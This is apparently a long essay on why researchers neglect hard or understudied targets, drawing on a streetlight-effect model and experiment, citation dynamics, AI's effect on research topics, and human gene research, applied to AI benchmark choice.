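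O'Connor presents her model as a possible explanation and doesn't fit it to data. She also notes that it leaves out how little time young researchers have to publish before they need a job, which could favour dependable projects. Still, her condition about students is useful for hard evaluation targets. A first success that comes as reusable code is easy to pass on, like the laboratory recipes and mail-order materials in Fujimura's account of cancer research, but one that depends on a single person's unusual skill may leave no students able to continue the work.

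### A known, fairly good option can stop exploration

The scientists in Gross and Bergstrom's model avoid risk because they dislike uncertainty. But *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) shows how even people who are indifferent to risk may leave a promising problem alone if they already know of a fairly good one. The streetlight effect means searching where data already exist, even when better answers probably lie elsewhere.

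Their model has several projects and at least as many people as projects. Each project has a low, medium or high value. Everyone knows how likely each value is, but nobody knows which project has which value. In each of two periods, people choose a project one after another, seeing what the people before them chose but not how it turned out. At the end of the period, everyone learns the value of every project that somebody tried. Everyone who chooses a project receives its full value, no matter how many others chose it, and each person's total payoff is the sum of what they receive in the two periods.

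If nobody knows anything at the start, people spread out over all the projects and then all move to the best one they have found. If everyone instead knows from the start that one project has medium value, this knowledge does harm when two conditions hold.

The first is that the medium project is good enough for each individual. Someone who explores gives up the medium value, M, in the first period and receives the average value of an unknown project. In return, they have some chance of finding a high value, H, to use in the second period. Exploring alone doesn't pay if

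M − average value > (chance of a high project) × (H − M).

The second condition is that the group would have earned more with no information. If everyone takes the medium project twice, each person earns 2M. For the condition to hold, 2M must be less than the average value of an unknown project plus the expected value of the best project that the whole group would find by exploring.

In a simple example, there are five people and five projects. Each project is worth 0, 5 or 10, with probabilities of 60, 20 and 20 per cent, so an unknown project is worth 3 on average. If the five people explore all five projects, the chance that at least one is worth 10 is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent. The chance that the best is worth 5 is 0.8⁵ − 0.6⁵, or 25 per cent. Otherwise, all five are worth nothing. The best project is therefore worth 7.97 on average.

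| Situation | First period | Second period | Total per person | Chance that someone finds a 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing known, everyone explores | 3 | 7.97 | 10.97 | 67% |
| A 5 is known, everyone takes it | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0% |
| A 5 is known, you alone explore | 3 | 6 | 9 | 20% |
| A 5 is known, one other person explores | 5 | 6 | 11 | 20% |

A lone explorer earns 3 on average in the first period. In the second, they take a 10 if they found one and otherwise return to the 5, for an average of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 6. Their total of 9 is less than the 10 they would get without exploring, so nobody explores. Everyone therefore earns 10, but they would have averaged 10.97 if they had known nothing. According to Hoelzemann and colleagues' formulas, this happens in the example whenever the medium value is between 4 and about 5.63.

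In the last row of the table, an explorer loses 1 but gives each of the other four people an extra 1, because they can all use whatever the explorer finds. The group gains 3 overall, but each person would like someone else to explore.

The information would help if the group could agree to send one person to each of the four unknown projects and the fifth to the known one. The average would then be 11.35, which is higher than with no information. The group would gain by sending at least one person to explore as long as the medium value was below about 6.67, which is not the cutoff the second condition might suggest. Above that, everyone is right to settle for the known project.

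### What happened in the laboratory

Hoelzemann and colleagues tested the model in December 2024 with 180 people, mostly students, recruited through an economics laboratory in Vienna. Participants watched a video of the rules online, passed a quiz, and played 20 rounds in anonymous groups of five. In each round they looked for gems in five mountains. Each mountain held a topaz (60 per cent chance), a ruby (20 per cent) or a diamond (20 per cent). Topazes were worth 1 to 3 units, rubies 6 or 7, and diamonds 11 to 12. All these combinations met the two conditions. Participants received their earnings from one randomly chosen round, a participation fee, and their winnings from a separate test of their attitude to risk.

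In some rounds, players could see from the start what one mountain held. In the main part of the experiment, which had 120 participants and 480 rounds, any number of people could choose the same mountain without reducing its value.

| Visible at the start | Rounds | Group earnings, % of maximum | Unknown mountains explored | Found a diamond, if there was one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 160 | 73 | 83% | 100% |
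| A topaz | 80 | 75 | 89% | 100% |
| A ruby | 160 | 68 | 45% | 46% |
| A diamond | 80 | 99 | 3% | 100% |

Compared with showing nothing, showing a ruby lowered group earnings by about 5 per cent and the chance of finding a diamond by 56 per cent, after adjustment for differences between sessions and rounds. Groups that saw a ruby earned more in the first period, but their shortfall in the second was larger than that gain. Showing a topaz made no significant difference to any of the three outcomes.

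The effect was weaker than the model predicts. Nobody should have explored after seeing a ruby, according to the model, but groups tried 45 per cent of the unknown mountains. Players were about as likely to turn down the ruby in late rounds as in early ones, so practice didn't bring them closer to the prediction.

It is also unclear how much of the effect came from players leaving exploration to others. More risk-averse players were more likely to take the ruby. When nothing was visible, every choice in the first period was a gamble, but a visible ruby gave cautious players a safe option. Players who disliked gambling would have produced some of the same pattern even if they never thought about the rest of their group. A version in which people played alone could have separated the two causes, but the experiment didn't include one.

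Another 60 people played under rules that reduced earnings when players crowded onto the same mountain. When only the first three people to choose a mountain received anything, showing a ruby no longer had a significant effect on earnings. It still reduced exploration by about 20 percentage points and the chance of finding a diamond by about 24 points, though the second figure is only weakly significant. When only the first person to choose a mountain received anything, the ruby had no effect on exploration or discovery. This result was almost guaranteed, since with five players and five mountains everyone had to go somewhere different to earn anything. Each of these two versions had only 120 rounds, so the estimates are rough.

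The participants were strangers playing for about 15 euros, so they also had much less at stake than researchers choosing a career. Hoelzemann and colleagues later tested the model on records of research into disease genes.

### What this implies for hard tests

A popular benchmark on which new methods reliably gain a few points is like the visible ruby, because researchers know roughly what they will get from working on it. If a harder target might be worth much more but probably won't reward the first person who tries, everyone can have a good reason to stay with the popular benchmark, even if nobody is lazy, badly informed or afraid of risk. In the example, the unknown projects together offered a better result for the group, but people left them alone because a known project was fairly good.

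This result depends on several assumptions, including the short time horizon. With two periods, an explorer has only one in which to use a discovery. With four, someone who explores alone expects 3 + 3 × 6 = 21, compared with 20 from staying with the known project. People might still wait for someone else to explore first, but whoever did so would no longer expect to lose by it. A researcher with a permanent job may therefore find a hard target worthwhile when a colleague on a two-year contract is right to avoid it. This fits the comment by the senior investigator in Fujimura's study that new assistant professors stay away from fundamental problems.

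The result also requires that latecomers do nearly as well as pioneers. In Kitcher's example, chemists leave a crowded method because they have to compete for credit, and the priority rule has the same effect in Strevens's account. The streetlight model leaves out this competition. Which assumption is more accurate depends on the field. Hoelzemann and colleagues cite an estimate that papers reporting a finding second receive about 79 per cent as many citations as the first papers. If that is typical, researchers who come second lose much less credit than the priority rule suggests, and crowding won't drive many people towards neglected problems. Competition could push more people away from crowded benchmarks, though, if papers that come second on a leaderboard are harder to publish.

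Finally, the model assumes that a single attempt reveals what a project is worth. It therefore describes untried targets well, but not targets where someone has tried and failed. The players in Vienna could safely ignore a mountain once they had seen a topaz in it. A score of zero on a hard test is less conclusive, because the target may be worthless or the first method may have been wrong. Neither the model nor the experiment shows how people respond when they can't tell which.

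## What publication and citation records show

A small share of scientific papers receives a large share of the citations. The simplest explanation is preferential attachment, in which papers that already have many citations are more likely to be cited again.

Suppose two equally good papers appear on the same day, and each one's chance of getting the next citation is proportional to its citations so far plus one. Each is equally likely to get the first citation. If paper A gets it, A has a two in three chance of getting the second, and if it gets that too, a three in four chance of getting the third. In the long run, every split of the citations is equally likely, so in one case out of five, one paper ends up with more than 90 per cent of them. The paper that gets the first citation has a 75 per cent chance of finishing ahead, and a paper that gets the first three has a 94 per cent chance.

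*Scale-free identity* (2024) reports that most studies of citation networks have found that papers gain new citations roughly in proportion to the number they already have. But this advantage starts only once a paper has a critical mass of citations, so papers that few people notice don't benefit from it.

### Separating luck from quality

Citation records alone can't show whether a paper has more citations because of early luck or because it is better, since good papers do well both early and late. Researchers can separate the two by assigning early success at random. Arnout van de Rijt and colleagues did this in experiments on four websites, described in a university press release, *Success really does breed success, unique online experiments find* (2014).

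| Website | What a random group received | Later success with the boost | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kickstarter (crowdfunding) | A donation | 70% attracted further donations | 39% |
| Epinions (product reviews) | A favourable rating | 90% became "very helpful" reviews | 77% |
| Wikipedia | An award for a productive editor | 40% won another award | 31% |
| Change.org (petitions) | 12 signatures | 66% gained another signature | 52% |

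Larger boosts didn't help in proportion. Giving a project twice as much money, for example, didn't make it twice as successful.

The evidence from petitions is weaker than the table suggests. Boosted petitions gained an average of 2.32 signatures and the others 1.74, a difference that was not statistically significant. Van de Rijt, Akin and colleagues therefore posted 400 petitions of their own and started each with 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures (*Success-Breeds-Success in Collective Political Behavior*, 2016). When people who signed more than one petition are excluded, petitions that started with 5 signatures gained an average of 0.47 and those that started with 59 gained 0.81. The effect was real but tiny, at about one extra signature for every 150 initial ones. But the experiment measured only how people react to seeing a higher number. Popular petitions normally also get more exposure, which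 could make the total effect much larger.

An undeserved bad start may hurt less than a good one helps. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment in which Muchnik and colleagues randomly gave an upvote, a downvote or nothing to more than 100,000 new comments on a website. The initial upvote led to more upvotes, while the initial downvote led to both more downvotes and more upvotes, and the downvoted comments ended up no worse off than comments given no initial vote. Research may not recover as easily, because users can correct a bad rating with one click, but showing that a failed line of research was promising after all may take years.

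Nobody in these experiments was choosing a research topic. A first gain on a hard benchmark might also have a stronger effect than an arbitrary donation, because it gives other researchers evidence that the target is tractable.

### Why a slow start is costly

Wang, Song and Barabási (2013), in *Quantifying Long-Term Scientific Impact*, add two things to preferential attachment. One is ageing, since every paper's novelty eventually fades. The other is fitness, which stands for how new and important other scientists find the paper. The chance that a paper receives a citation at a given age is then proportional to

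fitness × citations so far × ageing factor.

From this they derive the total number of citations a paper has at age t:

30 × (e^(λΦ) − 1).

Here λ is the paper's fitness relative to other papers, and 30 is the number of references in a typical new paper. Φ rises from 0 to 1 as the paper ages, faster for some papers than for others. A paper therefore eventually collects 30 × (e^λ − 1) citations, however slowly they arrive.

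As an illustration, take a quick paper with a fitness of 1 and a slow paper with a fitness of 1.5. The quick one has an impact time, roughly the time a paper takes to collect the bulk of its citations, of two years. The slow one has an impact time of eight years. If their citations are equally spread out (σ = 1 in the model), the formula gives these totals:

| Years since publication | Quick paper | Slow paper |
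|---|---|---|
| 2 | 19 | 4 |
| 5 | 38 | 18 |
| 20 | 51 | 73 |
| No limit | 52 | 104 |

The slow paper will eventually have twice as many citations, but it doesn't overtake the quick one until its twelfth year. A hiring committee that counted citations after five years would prefer the quick paper's author. In this model, a slow start doesn't reduce a paper's final citation count, but its author may have left research long before the citations arrive.

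Wang and colleagues found a similar effect in the journal *Cell*. The impact factor, a common measure of a journal's standing, counts only citations to papers from the previous two years. *Cell*'s impact factor fell from 38.7 in 1998 to around 30 a decade later. But the model's estimate of the total citations a *Cell* paper would eventually receive rose from 366 for 1996 to 573 for 2005. The papers were taking longer to gather citations, with an impact time of 4 years instead of 2.4, so fewer of their citations fell within the two years that counted.

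Wang and colleagues used the model to predict a range of later citations for papers that *Physical Review* journals published in the 1960s, based on each paper's first five years of citations. Thirty years after publication, 93.5 per cent of the papers were still within their range. The model can't predict sudden revivals, such as the surge of citations to Erdős and Rényi's work on random networks four decades after they published it. Early citations are a fair guide to later ones for most papers, but not for those cited most in the long run.

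Wang and colleagues infer a paper's fitness in this model from its citations and call it a measure of the community's response, so it doesn't measure scientific value. A paper on an important problem that everyone wrongly ignored would have low fitness.

### Whether risky research pays

Citation records can also help show whether risky projects are cited enough when they succeed to make up for the ones that fail. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013) examined this for biomedical chemistry in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, using about 6.5 million abstracts from MEDLINE, a database of medical and biological literature. They counted two chemicals as linked once both had appeared in the same article. Later articles could repeat that link, make a new link between known chemicals, or "jump" by introducing a chemical new to the database. They also distinguished links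 within a cluster of closely related chemicals from links between clusters.

Between 1983 and 2008, 85.8 per cent of the links in published articles were repeats, 12.4 per cent were new and 1.8 per cent were jumps. These shares hardly changed, even though untried links grew from 22 to 188 times the number of known links. Foster and colleagues conclude that scientists were not taking full advantage of the opportunities, even if the overwhelming majority of untried links were worthless. But it is hard to say what share of links should have been new without knowing how many untried links were worth trying.

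Their comparison of risk and reward is more relevant to neglect. Articles that only repeated known links received an average of 8.38 citations in the three years after publication, compared with 11.00 for articles with a new link and 12.90 for those with a jump. For someone who cares only about expected citations, a new link is worth trying if its chance of success is at least 8.38 / 11.00, or 76 per cent, of the chance for a repeat. For a jump, the threshold is 65 per cent. Foster and colleagues think the real chances are lower than this, which would make repeating known links the better strategy. They couldn't check, because projects that never led to a publication don't appear in the database.

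Some scientists take the risk anyway, and Foster and colleagues suggest that they hope for fame. The researchers found that articles by 7,594 winners of 137 prizes contained more jumps, and more new links within clusters, than the average article. The same was true of the most highly cited articles. We would expect this if risk-taking occasionally brings great recognition. But prize winners are the people whose risks succeeded, so the comparison doesn't show how often such risks succeed.

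Three years may also be too short to judge novel work. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) studied its delayed recognition, and *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) cites research on "sleeping beauties", papers that scientists recognise only after a long delay. If risky articles tend to be cited late, the figures from Foster and colleagues understate how many citations they eventually receive. Late citations wouldn't help a scientist who needs a new job in three years, but they would give funders a reason to judge people over longer periods.

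### New work in very large fields

Papers may be less likely to gain recognition gradually in a large field. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) analysed 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. When electrical and electronic engineering produced about 10,000 papers a year, the most-cited 1 per cent of papers received 8.6 per cent of the citations. At 100,000 papers a year, they received 16.7 per cent, and the share going to the less-cited half fell from 43.7 per cent to just over 20 per cent.

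The ranking of the most-cited papers also changed less from year to year in larger fields. Chu and Evans found that the correlation between one year's ranking of a field's 50 most-cited papers and the next year's was about 0.25 in fields with 1,000 new papers a year and 0.74 in fields with 100,000. New papers in large fields were also less likely to reach the most-cited 0.1 per cent. Papers from 1980 that did reach it typically took nine years in a field with 1,000 papers a year, but less than one year in a field with 100,000.

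Chu and Evans attribute this to overload. Readers who can't keep up fall back on well-known papers, and authors cite those papers to show where their own work fits. So many new ideas compete at once that none can gradually build a following. Artificial intelligence is one of the ten largest subjects in their data. If they are right, early visible progress should matter more in AI than in a small field, because a paper on a hard target that gets little notice in its first year is unlikely to become famous later.

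A settled set of leading papers may cause a field to grow, rather than the reverse. A young field may try many approaches until it finds a fruitful one, which then attracts more people. Chu and Evans found that field size mattered even after they accounted for the passage of time, and that experienced scientists cited the leading papers more often as their field grew. They accept that these findings don't rule out other causes. In Physics Today's *It's all too much*, an editor wondered whether averaging over a subject as broad as applied physics could produce spurious correlations.

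Part of the rise in the ranking correlation may also occur because chance affects rankings less in large fields, where the leading papers have many more citations. In a small field, the fiftieth paper on the list may have only a few more citations than the sixtieth, so chance reorders the list every year. This difference can't explain why new papers in large fields reach the top either quickly or not at all.

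### AI tools and data-rich topics

Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, studied what happens when a new tool makes some topics easier than others. They examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Using a language model on the titles and abstracts, they identified 310,957 papers (0.75 per cent) as using AI methods.

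Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it took an average of 7.33 years to lead their first research project, compared with 8.70 for those who didn't. The advantage in papers and citations remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, although they say they can't fully establish that AI caused it.

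Papers that used AI collectively covered a narrower range of subjects than papers that didn't. To measure this, Hao and colleagues used a language model to represent each paper as a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew 1,000 papers of each kind from each field and measured the distance from each group's centre to its farthest paper. Over 1,000 repetitions, the median distance was 4.63 per cent smaller for the papers that used AI.

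Hao and colleagues describe this as AI shrinking the range of topics that scientists study by 4.63 per cent, but the figure compares two groups of papers and doesn't measure the change in science as a whole. Fewer than one paper in a hundred used AI, so the overall effect would have been far smaller. The figure also depends on a single outlying paper in each sample, though a second measure based on how all the papers were distributed gave a similar result.

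Their explanation is that AI-assisted work moves to areas with plenty of data. They found almost no relationship between AI use and whether a topic was already popular, influential or favoured by funders, but the amount of available data did seem to matter. This looks like the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where it is easiest to look, and individual researchers benefit from it. The University of Chicago, where one of the researchers works, adds in its summary of the research that data-rich areas are where AI tools produce measurable gains on benchmarks. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue from these results in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that AI pushes scientists towards whatever they can quantify, and that institutions then come to treat everything else as unimportant.

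### Objections and conflicting evidence

Readers of the political scientist Henry Farrell's newsletter Programmable Mutter raised objections to the Hao study. One, who works at Google DeepMind, pointed out that the language model selects papers that share technical vocabulary, such as "neural network". These papers will lie closer together in a space built from their wording, whatever they are about. AI may also suit only some topics, in which case the papers that use it will be concentrated there even if no one has abandoned other topics. The same reader noted that, in the study's figures, papers *citing* AI-assisted work cover on average 3.46 per cent more ground than papers citing other work. Another reader objected that the study's definition of AI includes decades-old statistical methods such as logistic regression.

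Farrell replied that he took the study to mean that the ways scientists now use AI narrow science, not that AI must. This reading is reasonable, but it leaves the point about vocabulary unanswered.

*When AI Meets Science* (Castro-Torres, Giner-Miguelez and Crosas, 2026) classified 227 million works by their methods and counted topics instead of measuring distances between texts. In most fields, the five most common topics accounted for about 20 percentage points more of the AI-based work than of other work. Shared vocabulary is therefore unlikely to fully explain why AI-based work appears concentrated on fewer topics. But the count can't show whether AI drew scientists away from other topics or was more useful for some topics than others, because that would require knowing what the same scientists would have studied without it.

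The opposite happened when an AI system supplied the missing data. AlphaFold2 predicts the shapes of proteins, which laboratories otherwise have to determine through slow experiments. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Hill and Stein found that after AlphaFold2 was introduced, basic research on proteins with previously unknown structures increased relative to research on proteins with known structures. We would expect scientists to return this promptly if missing data had kept them away from those proteins. The increase also suggests that supplying data can redirect researchers' attention without changing how science rewards them.

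In a sample of over a million publications, Ding and colleagues found that those that used AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to be in the top tenth for creativity, which they measured by combining novelty with citations. This can be true even if AI narrows research, because a thousand papers may each combine ideas in an unusual way and still cover the same few topics.

### The missing measure of importance

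These studies measure how scientists distribute their attention, but none independently measures how much attention each topic deserves. Ding and colleagues, for example, use citations to judge whether novel work is also useful, so a valuable topic that scientists ignored would look worthless.

Citations can also be a poor guide to the quality of work on popular topics. Castro-Torres and colleagues found that AI-based papers were more likely than others to be cited, but that journals in many fields retracted them more often. Dentistry had one of the smaller gaps in the health sciences, with 0.92 retractions per 1,000 AI-based publications and 0.44 per 1,000 others.

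Concentration may be the right response if a few topics are much more important or tractable than the rest. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that overlapping work can help with replication and produce solid solutions to central problems. It is similarly unclear whether AI research is right to concentrate on a few popular benchmarks. For individual human genes, however, genetics can provide a partial, independent measure of importance.

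## Human genes: a case where importance and ease can be measured apart

Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, and scientists have had a nearly complete list of them since the draft genome of 2001. They can therefore test every gene in the same way, including those nobody has chosen to study. These tests, called genome-wide screens, provide evidence of a gene's importance that doesn't depend on how many papers have been written about it.

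One kind of screen compares the DNA of many people with and without a disease and looks for genes that differ between the two groups. Another counts broken copies of each gene in the population. If chance mutations should have produced many broken copies but almost nobody carries one, losing the gene is probably harmful. Biologists can also disable genes one at a time in cells or animals. *Predicting human disease mutations and identifying drug targets* (2019), a review of this work in mice, notes that laboratories tend to return to familiar genes and had left about 6,000 mouse genes unexplored. Large screens test familiar and unexplored genes in the same way.

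A screen that finds no effect is weaker evidence than one that finds an effect. According to *Beyond Mendel* (2026), disabling many genes in the laboratory had no obvious effect, but tests under more natural conditions usually reveal further functions.

### What predicts a gene's share of attention

Stoeger, Gerlach and colleagues (2018), in *Large-scale investigation of the reasons why potentially important genes are ignored*, tried to predict the number of papers on each gene from 430 physical, chemical and biological features, such as the gene's length and how much RNA cells make from it. They trained a statistical model on 90 per cent of the genes and tested it on the rest. The rank correlation between the predicted and actual numbers of papers was 0.64, and a model with only 15 of the features reached 0.61.

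Biologists had already suspected that all 15 features affect how easily a gene could be studied with traditional methods. But four of them measure how well people or cells tolerate mutations in the gene, which is also a sign of importance, so the model doesn't cleanly separate ease from importance. A rank correlation of 0.61 leaves almost two thirds of the variation in the genes' ranks unexplained.

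History explains some of the rest. Genes reported by 1991 made up 16 per cent of all genes but accounted for 49 per cent of the literature in 2015. When Stoeger and colleagues added the year of a gene's first report to the model, the correlation rose to 0.75. Even among closely related genes, the one numbered first, such as AKT1, tends to have more papers than the second, AKT2. This looks like preferential attachment, but biologists may have found some genes first because those genes were easier to find.

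Importance does affect attention. The most studied genes were three to five times as likely as the least studied to be ones that people can't easily do without, or to have been identified in disease screens. But they received about 13 times as much attention. Suppose these relative likelihoods are a fair measure of importance, and effort should be proportional to importance times tractability. The gap would then be justified if the most studied genes were also 2.6 to 4.3 times as tractable. That is quite possible, so the 13-fold gap doesn't prove neglect by itself.

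The evidence is stronger for some individual genes. C1orf106 has the second-strongest genetic association with ulcerative colitis, and its activity changes in an unusually large number of experiments. Nobody followed this up until shortly before Stoeger and colleagues published their study, when experiments showed that the gene helps control the stability of junctions between cells.

Strong evidence that a gene is important can also lead researchers to study it despite the difficulty. Most adult tissues contain no detectable RNA from the gene TERT. Genes like this usually have few papers written about them, but biologists study TERT heavily because its absence restrains excess cell growth. Stoeger and colleagues also found six genes whose literature was growing quickly after scientists recognised their medical importance.

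Scientists have completely overlooked few of the most important human genes. *The characteristics of early-stage research into human genes* (Stoeger and Amaral, 2022) reports that by 2018, 86 per cent of human genes had been named in at least one title or abstract. Among genes under the strongest evolutionary pressure, only 2.2 per cent had not been named. But a gene can be named without being studied much. Since the late 1990s, genes first named within the previous five years have received less than their share of papers, even after adjustment for signs of importance from population genetics, mouse experiments or disease screens.

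### Exploratory grants and risks for junior researchers

Funding for exploratory research didn't correct the imbalance. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest funder of the life sciences, has exploratory grants that don't require preliminary data. According to a scientist in Fujimura's study, a lack of such data kept new assistant professors away from fundamental problems. Stoeger and colleagues found that 5 per cent of genes still accounted for half of the publications from these grants, much as in the literature as a whole. Grants for innovation and for training scientists followed the same pattern.

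A plausible reason is that the grants removed one obstacle but left applicants to choose the gene, and didn't change how future employers would judge them. The NIH later started a programme for little-studied genes. Stoeger and Amaral cite a study that found the agency gave novel genes disproportionate support compared with other funders, and they call this a partial success. The overall imbalance between genes hasn't yet changed much. Phan, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *A longitudinal analysis of function annotations of the human proteome*, measured how much detail a major database held on each human protein's function, and found that inequality between proteins remained high from 2013 to 2022.

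Stoeger and colleagues warn that working on little-studied genes could put junior scientists' careers at risk. They followed researchers who didn't yet run their own laboratories, and counted them as principal investigators once they had published at least two co-authored papers as last author. Researchers who published on the least-studied fifth of genes were less likely to become principal investigators. Northwestern University's *Human Genes*, a summary of the research for general readers, gives the reduction as 50 per cent. Most of the disadvantage disappeared for researchers who worked on the middle fifth.

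This doesn't show that the choice of gene harmed anyone's career. For example, students in poorly connected laboratories may be more likely to work on obscure genes, and would have had worse prospects anyway.

The citation records seem to contradict the career figures. Stoeger and Amaral found that since the mid-2000s, papers on new or recently named genes have been twice as likely to become highly cited as papers on older genes. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* (Richardson, Tejedor Navarro and colleagues, 2024) found that papers on less-studied genes have typically received more citations since 2001. Both patterns can be true if work on obscure genes yields fewer papers but more highly cited ones. Citation records leave out projects that never produced a paper, and such a project can set back a junior researcher's career.

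### Where understudied genes drop out

Richardson and colleagues looked for the stage at which scientists abandon these genes. They took the genes that stood out in four kinds of screen and checked which ones the scientists who ran the screens named in their titles or abstracts. They then did the same for later papers that cited the screens.

| What the screen looked for | Screening papers | Genes that stood out | Named by the screening papers | Named by citing papers |
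|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of disabling a gene in cells | 15 | 9,268 | 18 | 19 |
| Changes in gene activity | 148 | 18,295 | 161 | 692 |
| Proteins that attach to each other | 296 | 7,919 | 311 | 407 |
| Genetic differences linked to a trait | 450 | 1,043 | 413 | 319 |

An abstract has room for only a few genes, so the scientists had to leave most of them out. In the screens that disabled genes or measured their activity, the genes that stood out had been studied about as much as human genes in general, but the ones the scientists named in their abstracts had been studied much more. Later papers made similar choices or reduced the bias slightly. The main loss of understudied genes therefore came between the end of the experiment and the published write-up.

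Screens for genetic differences were a partial exception, because the typical gene that stood out in them was already better studied than 75 per cent of all genes.

Standing out in a screen isn't always strong evidence of importance, because 18,295 genes, more than nine tenths of all human genes, stood out in at least one activity screen. Richardson and colleagues also couldn't tell why scientists left a gene out. A team might have tried to follow up an obscure gene and failed, or never tried.

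Practical convenience seems to matter. Of 45 factors proposed to influence which genes researchers choose, 33 were significantly associated with that choice in at least one kind of screen. The most informative yes-or-no factor was whether a shared catalogue offered a plasmid for the gene. A plasmid is a ring of DNA that biologists use to put a gene into cells. These plasmids resemble the mail-order probes in Fujimura's account of cancer research. But laboratories make plasmids for the genes they already study, so the availability of a plasmid is partly a result of past attention to the gene.

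COVID-19 had no literature before 2020, which gave biologists something close to a fresh start. Stoeger and Amaral (2020), in *COVID-19 research risks ignoring important host genes due to pre-established research patterns*, examined 10,395 COVID-19 papers that mentioned human genes. The first 100 genes to appear in the papers were 29 per cent more likely than the others to have stood out in one of four genome-wide screens, but they appeared about 31 times as often. Most of the genes mentioned were already popular with researchers before the pandemic.

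There were good reasons for some of this. Familiar genes were more likely to have existing drugs that doctors could try. For three of the four screens, the ignored genes were also less likely to have antibodies, which biologists use to detect proteins and can't always make within a few days. In an emergency, it made sense to start with genes that already had tools. Stoeger and Amaral also had less than a year of papers to examine, too little time for many follow-up projects to finish.

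### When a fairly good find slows the search

Researchers can also settle on a gene because early results look promising. Hoelzemann and colleagues tested their streetlight model on the search for genes that cause disease. In this model, a known, fairly good option discourages exploration.

Two disorders illustrate the idea. Tangier disease leaves people with extremely little HDL cholesterol in their blood. In 1982 researchers found a moderate link with a gene called APOA1, which drew attention away from other candidates, and they didn't identify the real cause, ABCA1, until 1999. For Gardner syndrome, which affects the colon, early studies found only weak links. Researchers searched more widely and found the gene responsible in 1991.

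For a systematic test, Hoelzemann and colleagues used a database that scores the evidence linking each gene to each disease. They treated links in the top 10 per cent of scores as breakthroughs and those in the next 30 per cent as mediocre. For each disease, they recorded the best link found by 2000 and then looked at what happened up to 2019.

In their introduction, which refers to 3,864 diseases, they report that a breakthrough was 16 percentage points less likely after a mediocre early find than after only weak ones. A mediocre find also delayed the breakthrough by an average of 2.8 years. Their detailed results, from a sample of 5,519 diseases, show smaller effects of 10.5 points and 1.7 years. With an earlier version of the scores, from 2015, the effects were about 5 points and 0.9 years. The effects have the same direction in all three sets of results, but their size is uncertain.

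Diseases with a mediocre early find may have had no better gene to discover. Hoelzemann and colleagues therefore looked for something that influences which genes researchers try first but is otherwise unrelated to the chance of a breakthrough. Many human genes have a counterpart in mice, which makes them cheaper to study, and these genes entered the literature 2.6 years earlier on average. The share of these genes that are mediocre candidates differs by disease. It was 7 out of 27 for Tangier disease but only 2 out of 23 for Gardner syndrome. If this share is a matter of luck, then luck made some diseases more likely to have a mediocre early find, and comparing diseases with high and low shares reveals the effect.

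By this method, a mediocre early find lowered the chance of a breakthrough by 60 percentage points and delayed it by almost 16 years. These figures are too large to take literally. The method compared diseases with a mediocre find to all others, including the more than half of diseases that already had a breakthrough by 2000. The share of a disease's mouse-related genes that are mediocre also may not be pure luck, since a higher share leaves fewer genes that could be breakthroughs. The scores also rise with publications and mouse experiments, so they partly measure past attention.

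The timing of researchers' choices is more convincing evidence. After the first mediocre find for a disease, the number of new genes that researchers tried per paper fell by 24 per cent of its average, with no sign of a decline before then. Even among diseases for which scientists had found a breakthrough gene by 2019, they took longer to find it when an early find had been mediocre.

Weak early results were associated with a wider search, which doesn't fit the idea that early failure drives researchers away. But Hoelzemann and colleagues included only diseases with at least ten publications. If researchers gave up on a disease after two or three disappointing papers, it would be missing from the main analysis.

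### How much of the gap is difficulty

The strongest argument that understudied genes are harder to study comes from Eswaran, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary and functional constraints structure human gene research visibility*. They compared the 500 genes with the most papers with 500 random genes from the lower half of the ranking that had at least ten papers each. The typical understudied gene produced about a quarter as much RNA and was more restricted to particular tissues. Understudied genes also tended to be evolutionarily younger, so they are less likely to have counterparts in laboratory animals. These features would make standard experiments harder, but Eswaran and colleagues didn't measure how often experiments on such genes fail or how long they take.

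In a wider analysis of 17,353 genes, they estimated how the number of papers on a gene varied with each feature, holding the others constant. Their coefficients imply that a gene had about 62 per cent more papers if its RNA production was one standard deviation higher. It had about 17 per cent fewer if it was one standard deviation younger, and 3 per cent fewer if it was one standard deviation more restricted to particular tissues. These differences are small compared with the full range, from tens of papers for many genes to more than ten thousand for a few. But the features are rough measures of difficulty, so difficulty itself could matter more than these estimates suggest.

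Understudied genes have accumulated more changes to their proteins over the course of evolution than well-studied genes, which suggests that those changes did less harm. They may therefore be less important on average and deserve somewhat less attention, even if they are no harder to study.

Many neglected genes can still be studied. Rocha, Jayaram and colleagues (2023), in *Functional unknomics*, silenced 260 genes of unknown function that humans share with fruit flies. Flies couldn't survive without some of them, and silencing others affected fertility, movement or resistance to stress. We can't learn much from this about the youngest genes, which flies don't have. But Stoeger and colleagues found that 83 per cent of the human genes that had never received a full publication's worth of attention already had some data that could guide an experiment.

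We can't say exactly how much of the neglect comes from habit and how much from difficulty, because past attention makes a gene easier to study. Each project can leave behind antibodies, plasmids and background knowledge, so choosing a familiar gene may be sensible even if that gene was no easier to begin with. Most likely, the methods of the 1980s and 1990s gave some genes a head start, and accumulated tools and career incentives have preserved much of it. Lasting difficulty probably matters most for young genes that are active in only a few tissues. It doesn't explain well why C1orf106 went unstudied for so long, since that gene had strong evidence behind it and yielded a result once somebody tried.

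### What carries over to evaluation targets

Shared code and earlier results make a popular benchmark easier to work on, just as antibodies and plasmids make a popular gene easier to study. The difficulty of working on a neglected target today may therefore be a poor guide to how hard it would be once someone had built such tools for it. The experience with exploratory grants suggests that general funding for new ideas could go mostly to familiar targets unless funders specify which targets they want studied.

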